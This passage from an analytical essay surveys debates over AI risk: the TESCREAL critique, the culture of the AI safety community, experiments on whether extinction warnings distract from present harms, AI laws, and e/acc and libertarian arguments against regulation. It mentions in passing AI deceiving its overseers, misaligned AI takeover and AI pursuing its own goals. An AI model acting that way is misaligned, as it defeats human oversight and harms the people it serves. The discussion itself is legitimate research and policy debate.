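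Gebru and Torres would answer that they aren't relying on ancestry alone. On DAIR's page introducing the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they write that racism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI, as a result of its roots. Evidence could confirm or refute that claim, but quotations from prominent people show only that those people said objectionable things. Showing that the attitudes are widespread would require comparing these communities with others, such as other software engineers or other philosophers. Even if the attitudes are widespread, that wouldn't show that the people who hold them are wrong about the dangers of AI.

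Ozy Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the bundle hides real disagreement. Brennan contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to AI research, with Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will cost lives. Torres had already argued in 2023 that "doomers" and accelerationists want much the same future, with digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres treats the bundle as a single movement that goes back to the early 1990s.

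Brennan accepts part of this. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want elections and free speech, and the concept of TESCREAL might similarly help an outsider see what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common. The concept is less useful to anyone deciding what the law should be, because that dispute is mostly about the probability that AI kills everyone, and TESCREAL groups together people who disagree about it. By Brennan's account, Torres, a leading critic of the bundle, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, a position close to Yudkowsky's on policy.

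The most damaging objection is that many people fear AI without holding any of these views. Brennan knows effective altruists who worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and the case for taking the risk seriously doesn't need longtermism, as Alexander and others had already argued. Hinton and Bengio are harder cases for the thesis, because Gebru agrees that both came from outside the bundle. She attributes Hinton's change of mind partly to his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Bengio's to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The paper qualifies its claim that these ideologies drive the race, noting that "not everyone associated with the goal" subscribes to them.

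That qualification is sensible, but it is a large concession. If outsiders can examine the arguments and come to share the fear, someone has to answer them. Gebru did say in the same conversation that much of what Hinton said made no sense, but she spent more time on whom he knew. An explanation based on social ties is also very hard to refute, because any expert who becomes worried will have talked to someone who was already worried.

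Brennan makes a similar mistake in the other direction. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan concludes that the critique of TESCREAL comes from a rejection of technological progress. Brennan is right that such a halt would be disastrous for people who depend on ventilators or incubators. But Torres's opinion of economic growth has no bearing on whether AI companies use talk of safety to avoid accountability. Gebru, who builds AI systems herself, wants narrower technology rather than less of it.

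*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the TESCREAL thesis by arguing that the humanity the bundle promises to save does not include Black and other marginalised people.

### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied much the same people but paid less attention to their intellectual predecessors. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group that shares habits for producing knowledge together. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

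Ahmed and her colleagues mainly argue that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, take advice from 80,000 Hours, get a research grant, and later judge a prize or contribute to a forecast that persuades the next student. In a summary of the project for Princeton CITP, Ahmed adds that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees that they will keep influencing how people discuss AI.

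If this is right, agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters who learned about AI from the same forum are not independent sources. Cremer had made a similar complaint after FTX collapsed.

But every field, including AI ethics, trains its own recruits and judges its own work, so what matters is how much outside criticism gets in. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, offers some evidence that the community is less uniform than it looks from outside. Many of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers met more opposition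 to such views than they had expected. The sample is small, and people can disagree about details while sharing the premise that Ahmed and colleagues wanted to examine.

### Safety on whose terms?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate. They did not ask anyone to stop worrying about advanced AI, but argued that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit both its current and potential dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying AI together with the social systems around it. For example, a surveillance model that does exactly what its owner wants may count as aligned in the technical sense without protecting the people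 it watches.

Critics also noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. This is a more plausible case of diverted money than any involving Moskovitz, because each company pays for both from the same budget. It still doesn't prove that money was diverted, since the companies might have cut those teams anyway.

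"Only" is too strong if it implies that technical work is secondary. Better institutions won't help much if nobody knows how to stop a model from deceiving the people in charge of it. But Lazar and Nelson gave the two camps something to work on together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting of AI safety and AI ethics researchers that Lazar co-organised in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) later argued that work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs within AI safety, and that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits.

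Some on the left did not want that merger. During the Bletchley summit, US vice president Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observed that even this speech, which many people praised for mentioning current harms, tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". That focus leaves out questions about power at work, such as whether an employer should be allowed to fire people by algorithm at all, even if the algorithm is perfectly safe.

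## Evidence on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so a critic who finds that newspapers neglect biased software still has to show that they would have covered it more if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) goes through the argument premise by premise and questions these causal steps. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which drew attention from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

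### Headlines and worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

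Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. In the third, they rated all three.

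The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The numbers in brackets are p-values, which Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they tested many hypotheses at once. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
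| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about the end of humanity made participants more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. Even after reading them, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

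The exception is the bottom row, where people in the second study who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, a result that only just missed significance. The larger third study did not replicate it. Working back from that study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes a drop as big as the one in the second study. But the two studies differed, since half of the second sample was British and its participants each rated one statement per type of outcome, while the third sample rated them all. Hoes and Gilardi say in the article, roughly, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a safer summary than their title.

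The design has a bigger limitation. Someone filling in a survey can give bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but a front page or a parliamentary session has limited room. The experiments also measured the effect of a single exposure, while the real warnings have gone on for years. Longer exposure can move people a lot further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. (These were people who chose to attend, so they weren't typical.)

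In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, offers a better interpretation, which is that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

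Extinction warnings may also draw less attention than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, whereas campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. A better experiment would vary what people read over several months, then give them a fixed sum to donate or a limited number of petitions to sign. They would then have to choose between causes, as the distraction argument assumes.

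### What newspapers covered

News coverage needs separate evidence, because editors may stop covering discrimination even if readers keep worrying about it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 articles that described some negative effect of AI. Only 7.2% of these articles mentioned existential risks, compared with 13.0% that mentioned discrimination and bias and about 25% that mentioned economic risks such as job loss.

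These figures are approximate. A language model sorted the articles with only moderate accuracy across the full set of categories, though the researchers kept the broad categories where it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls. An average over almost three years could also hide a surge of doomsday stories in mid-2023. In six Spanish newspapers, threats to civilisation and humanity were among the risks that journalists covered most in the year after ChatGPT's release.

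The word "discrimination" also covers very different complaints. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at American outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing outlets' articles on AI's harms and 24.9% of left-wing outlets'. But the right-wing stories included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while the left-wing ones included mortgage software that turned down people of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Some of the coverage in the 13.0% is therefore not about the harms Crawford and Gebru had in mind.

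Two studies offer some evidence on how news coverage of AI changed over time. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022, and found more coverage of everyday uses and current effects than of speculative futures. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a clear shift towards warnings after ChatGPT's release, with more references to "AI risks" that never specify a risk. Such vague references could make readers think of extinction, bias or no particular risk.

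So the critics are wrong if they mean that extinction dominated the news overall, but it may still have displaced some stories. Researchers could test this by comparing outlets that covered the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 heavily with similar outlets that barely mentioned it. If only the first group then ran fewer stories about discrimination than its earlier output would predict, that would be good evidence of displacement.

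### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

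They then mapped who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. They chose to track co-authorship rather than citations, so this is evidence about who works together, not about who reads whose work. A safety researcher may know the literature on bias well without having written a paper with anyone who works on it.

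The divide between AI safety and AI ethics research is real but less stark than Roytburg and Miller suggest. Half of the 4,564 authors in the network had work that matched both sets of keywords, so they don't fit neatly into either camp. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence reflects how researchers collaborate in general. Stronger evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

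The separation between safety and ethics research doesn't show that safety has displaced ethics, and these conferences include nearly equal numbers of papers on each. The similar counts are only weak evidence against displacement, because two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, which raises the number of ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument helps to explain the divide, but they don't test whether the argument is true.

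In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers to find out what safety researchers work on. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was "noise and outliers", meaning unreliable results from messy data, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes the few papers on existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh writes that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

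That counts against the idea that worry about extinction has taken over everything called "AI safety". It is less useful for judging the work that effective altruists fund, because the search included any suitable paper with a word beginning "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The small share for extinction also doesn't mean that the harms that worry the left get much attention. None of the eight types is discrimination or job loss, although privacy and ethical violations come up under some. Someone who thinks that researchers neglect those harms could blame a focus on engineering at least as plausibly as longtermism.

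Neither paper tracks funding, so they can't answer Gebru's complaint that safety funding diverts researchers. Researchers could test it by comparing the later work of people who narrowly won a safety grant with that of people who narrowly missed one. If many of those who missed out turned to bias or labour, the grants were probably diverting talent, but if they took jobs building AI products, Gebru's complaint would be much weaker. The collapse of FTX offers another test, because it suddenly took money away from people who had planned to work on AI safety.

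### Laws on discrimination and catastrophe

The main AI laws deal with present harms and catastrophic risks in different ways.

| Law | Discrimination and other present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans social scoring; sets strict duties for AI used in employment, education and law enforcement | Makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks" |
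| Colorado AI Act (2024) | As passed, required reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | No specific duties |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No specific duties | Makes large developers publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report imminent dangers to life within 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | No specific duties | Requires similar plans, covering misuse and loss of control, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

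The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that rules against present harms can pass together with rules for the most powerful models. According to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the law requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks, ensure human oversight and report serious incidents. The European Commission proposed rules of this kind in 2021, before ChatGPT. Negotiators kept them in 2023, when extinction warnings were at their most prominent, and added duties for powerful general-purpose models. They also agreed that public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Protection against present harms grew while politicians were hearing about extinction, though it might have grown more without the warnings.

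American states have tended to pass separate laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which describes the Californian and New York laws for comparison, presents them as emergency preparedness, and neither deals with biased hiring. (President Biden's 2023 order on AI had combined the two kinds of risk, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists discrimination and the undermining of workers' rights among those it covered.)

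Critics can point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, a practice close to what unions had complained about before the Bletchley summit. But Newsom said the bill was too broad and would burden employers using harmless tools, and he did not suggest that SB 53 made it unnecessary. State rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools also took effect that October. In Colorado, legislators postponed their discrimination law in 2025 after businesses complained about the cost of complying. Business opposition explains both states' decisions better than worry about extinction does.

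State officials don't seem to have been thinking much about extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 published reports from committees that American states had set up to study AI. Eleven mentioned unfair discrimination, and nine mentioned systems that work less well for some groups than for others. Only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, a risk that appears in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. If warnings about loss of control were crowding out state officials' attention to present harms, those warnings should appear in these reports.

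The federal record gives the critics a little more support. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. Security, robustness and governance failures came up more often than most economic and social risks, and the documents rarely discussed the devaluation of human work. But security and robustness are mostly practical problems with existing systems, so this pattern doesn't suggest that extinction warnings caused the neglect. The collection also typically leaves out general laws, such as civil rights laws, which already forbid some discrimination whether or not software causes it.

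A convincing study of displacement would have to examine individual provisions rather than whole laws. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) classifies the EU AI Act under safety and security and Colorado's act under civil and human rights, so a count based on these labels would miss the EU's rules on hiring. Researchers would also have to account for states keen to regulate AI probably passing more laws on both catastrophic risk and present harms, which could make the two seem to support each other even if they compete for legislators' time. They could study legislatures with short sessions, where time is scarcest, and check whether committees that took up a bill on catastrophic risk then dropped bills on hiring or lending that similar committees elsewhere went on to pass.

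## The accelerationist and libertarian answer, 2022 to 2023

Accelerationists, who had organised before ChatGPT came out, wanted companies to build much more AI, while critics on the left wanted companies to answer for the AI they had already built. In May 2022 someone calling himself Beff Jezos, after Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the movement's name as a jab at effective altruism and reports that Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. He and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, hosted live audio chats about technological progress. According to The Free Press, these drew fewer than ten people at first and later up to 10,000.

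### The will of the universe

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published the movement's theory that July. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to take on forms that capture more of that energy and turn it into waste heat. This is "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England.
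2. Living things are good at this, and intelligence helps them find more energy. Companies and states do the same on a larger scale, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" by speeding up technology and letting markets adapt to it.

The intelligence doesn't have to be human. Beff identifies as a "post-humanist" and expects consciousness to move to non-biological hardware in order to spread to the stars.

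*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the supposed physical principle as the core of e/acc. The principle goes further than the physics does. The notes derive it from a theorem that compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is to run backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A dropped egg breaks and almost never reassembles itself, because breaking produces entropy. But this ratio alone doesn't determine which of two different futures is more likely, because that also depends on how easily the system can reach each one. High energy use isn't unique to intelligence either, since a forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than a living forest does.

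The notes also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more, and use it to argue that competition works better than central control. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies try different things and fail, because other companies remain. But if human civilisation fails, there are no others for natural selection to act on.

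Even if the physics were right, the fourth step wouldn't follow, because something can be likely without being good. A reader commenting under the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. Another answer, in the e/acc summary, is that nobody can stop the acceleration and people "might as well embrace it". If that were true, regulators couldn't slow AI down and the movement would have no reason to oppose them. If they can, people have a choice, and accelerationists need to explain why faster is better.

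Their explanation is that more intelligence and consciousness in the universe would be good. That is a moral claim, which people can accept or reject without any thermodynamics. It also relies on the guess that conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombie" ones, which think but experience nothing. The notes dismiss the worry about zombies on those grounds. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* rejects the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness, but identifies this guess as a central crux. Nobody knows whether consciousness gives a competitive advantage. If it doesn't, acceleration could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing.

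This makes e/acc a bet on the far future, like longtermism, and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* treats the two movements as closely related. But the far future is a poor reason to hurry. If humanity could last a billion years, as in Bostrom's calculation, a ten-year delay would take up only one part in a hundred million of that time. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Someone who mainly wants to fill the universe with intelligence should therefore be very patient, unless they think that AI poses no risk or that waiting is dangerous.

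The founders say they aren't against all caution. The New Atlantis quotes Bayeslord, who calls "reliability engineering" valuable work but hopes that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" lose.

### Guillaume Verdon

Studio Dirt notes that e/acc called itself leaderless, though Beff Jezos was its most recognisable figure, with about 67,000 followers. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Verdon had founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup, so he stood to profit from faster AI development. This financial interest is a reason to check his arguments, just as owning shares in Anthropic is a reason to check those of AI safety researchers.

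By then the movement had powerful supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their online profiles. In *The Automation Race*, Roose describes hundreds of AI enthusiasts, mostly young men, dancing in a San Francisco nightclub that November while the musician Grimes played.

Verdon soon began giving interviews under his own name. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reports one in which Verdon defended billionaires as "proof-of-stake voting", a cryptocurrency term for systems that give people with more coins more say. He argued that people like Musk and Bezos had proved they could allocate capital well, whereas politicians won elections by speaking well on television. This is hard to reconcile with the notes, which warn that hierarchies fail when the people at the top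 are corrupt or badly informed. A few billionaires choosing humanity's direction is also a hierarchy, and Cremer and Kemp had objected to effective altruist funding for much the same reason.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) appeared on 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, and addressed five common fears about AI. He denied that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepted only the fifth fear, that AI would help bad people do bad things, and proposed to deal with it by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win the AI race.

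Andreessen argues that AI won't cause extinction because it is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no more goals of its own than a toaster. But a chess program can beat people without wanting to win in any human sense, and the case for AI safety requires only that a system might effectively pursue something its developers didn't intend. Andreessen has a better point when he asks what evidence would prove the fear wrong, because in 2023 few people who held it had named any. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, also thinks there is no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen mostly calls his opponents a cult. Jacobs also notes that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" early in the essay and as just code a few pages later.

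The essay's most influential idea came from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to oppose costly regulations, but found that some were afraid of losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this in 1983 using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol without competition. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* later spelled out the division of labour, in which the Baptists make the moral case in public and the bootleggers put money into politics.

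In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source rivals. This is a charge of *regulatory capture*, meaning that rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms of 2010, after which the largest American banks grew larger. David Sacks later made the same charge from the White House.

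Andreessen then weakens the model by applying it too broadly, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Yandle's bootleggers profit because a rule removes their competitors, but a university researcher's salary doesn't depend on removing competitors. If being paid is enough to make someone a bootlegger, then an investor whose firm profits when AI grows is a bootlegger for deregulation, as Jacobs more or less says.

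Yandle also suggested that a rule's details are a better test of capture than its list of supporters. Bootleggers care about the details, so the signs of capture include stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing businesses. In 1977, for example, Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. This pleased both environmentalists and producers of dirty coal. The table applies the same test to three AI proposals.

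| Rule | Who would pay | Would it protect the leading firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers on new coal plants (1977) | New power stations, even clean ones | Yes |
| Pause on training models beyond GPT-4 (March 2023) | Labs at the frontier, including OpenAI | Mostly not, because rivals could catch up with GPT-4, though not overtake it |
| Licences for the most capable models, which Altman proposed to the Senate (May 2023) | Anyone building such a model | Possibly, if newcomers find a licence harder to get |
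| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | No, because smaller rivals escape the heaviest duties |

The licensing proposal is the best example for Andreessen's argument. Andrew Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. But TIME had reported in June that OpenAI was lobbying the EU to weaken its AI law, which a company seeking regulation to protect it from competition would have less reason to do. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI, like most companies, wanted rules that cost it little.

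A rule that applies only to the largest firms can still hurt small ones. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, though legislators can raise it. Startups that build on a large model may also lose access to it, which is a real harm but far from amounting to a cartel.

Yandle thought that lasting regulation generally needs both Baptists and bootleggers, so finding them behind an AI law doesn't show whether the law is good or bad. The danger may also be real even if companies capture the regulation, as Andreessen admits when he writes that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

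### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 5,200 words and 113 uses of "We believe". The manifesto linked to both of e/acc's anonymous founders, and according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism.

The manifesto lists ideas that Andreessen considers enemies and says they have demoralised society for six decades. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* quotes the list, which includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management". The list combined the concerns of researchers who had spent the year arguing over whether extinction was a distraction from bias. The difference hardly mattered to Andreessen, because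 both groups wanted limits on what companies could build. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) mentions a separate group of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both his optimism and the calls for a pause as hype.

The most quoted claim is that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would lead to about six million deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, the delay would have to remove less than a hundredth of it. If the risk is zero, the delay would lead to six million deaths and save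 no one. The accelerationist conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, a question Andreessen had dismissed in June.

The word "murder" doesn't fit, because someone who delays a medicine to test it hasn't murdered the people who die in the meantime, even if the test was a mistake. Torres, criticizing longtermists from the opposite direction, made a similar jump from saying that they neglect living people to saying that they harm them.

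Accelerationists also rejected charity, effective altruism's most basic activity. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling charity "a waste" because it doesn't grow like a corporation, and Andreessen calling innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". Andreessen cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That is a good argument that new technology has done more for humanity than its inventors' profits suggest, but it doesn't address people who can't pay for the technology. Companies have long been able to make mosquito nets cheaply, yet donors still have to buy them for many of the families who need them.

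Even some people who shared Andreessen's enthusiasm disliked his list of enemies. A commentator in Fortune (2023) wanted the same abundance but argued that ethics and risk management help decide how to reach it. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus pointed out that the manifesto cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees. The columnist Ezra Klein, whom Mollman quotes, warned that such contempt for so much of society would turn people against policies for growth.

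Andreessen was a political insider, despite the manifesto's tone. Axios reported that he had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due to be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum the following week.

### The libertarian case without the thermodynamics

Opponents of AI regulation can make a more modest case without appealing to the will of the universe or claiming that AI is harmless. It begins with Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Each person knows their own circumstances, and prices let people adjust to one another without anyone understanding the whole. A central planner can't collect all that knowledge, partly because much of it goes out of date before it arrives. The e/acc notes make a version of this argument when they claim that regulators rely on models too simple for the societies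 they try to control.

Applied to AI, the argument is that no official in 2023 could have known which uses of a language model would prove valuable, so the way to find out was to let people try. This is convincing for most uses, where a bad product loses customers and injured people can sue. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because prices carry little information about harm to people who are neither buying nor selling, and because people can learn from an error only if someone survives it.

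Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, had turned this into a rule for governments in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their products are safe. His favourite precedent is the commercial internet, which the Clinton administration largely left to private companies in the 1990s. He worries that a society which tries to prevent every worst case will also prevent most of the best ones, and that nobody will notice the loss of, for example, a medicine that was never invented.

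The default matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is with AI. Thierer's rule lets developers proceed under uncertainty, while Price and Connelly's comparison with chest pain supports caution. Neither approach can be right for every technology. Thierer's rule is better when a mistake would be local and reversible, as with a bad tutoring program, but if a mistake could kill billions of people, waiting for a compelling case may mean waiting too long. His rule allows exceptions for serious harm, so much of the dispute is about how much evidence is enough.

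McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, later restated the case for a16z. He wants regulators to prove that a rule is necessary, and to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Regulating use would work for biased lending software, which does harm when a bank uses it, but it wouldn't help if the danger arose in the laboratory before the company sold anything.

McCune also argues that compliance costs protect large firms, because they can afford lawyers and startups can't. He notes that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the 2010 reforms. This is weak evidence, because the number of American banks had already fallen by more than half since the mid-1980s. The EU's 2018 privacy law provides better evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the weeks after it took effect, websites cut the number of outside technology vendors they used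 by about 15%, and the vendor market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. But that law covered firms of every size, and the AI rules aimed at the largest developers are designed to avoid this problem.

The last part of the case concerns power. Andreessen wanted no legal barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thought it would act as a check on the large companies and help students who couldn't pay for those companies' products. His business partner Ben Horowitz makes a similar case in a16z's *Ben Horowitz*, which discusses what would happen if a handful of labs dominated the industry. Many on the left also fear that outcome. Mozilla, which had just signed the unions' letter about the Bletchley summit, organised a statement during the summit defending openness in AI, and Ng signed it.

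Libertarians fear government control of AI even more than corporate control. Andreessen thought that stopping AI's spread would take a world government monitoring every computer, and Thierer warned in 2023 that global controls could themselves become a danger. Cremer and Kemp had raised the same objection to Bostrom's "freedom tags". The objection applies fully to a permanent worldwide ban, but not to a law requiring a dozen companies to publish their safety plans. Open models carry their own risk, because a developer who discovers that a released model is dangerous can't recall the copies.

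Andreessen isn't consistently libertarian. He wants government to work with companies on defence and to use the nation's full power to beat China. He objects mainly when government restricts what companies build.

### Defensive acceleration

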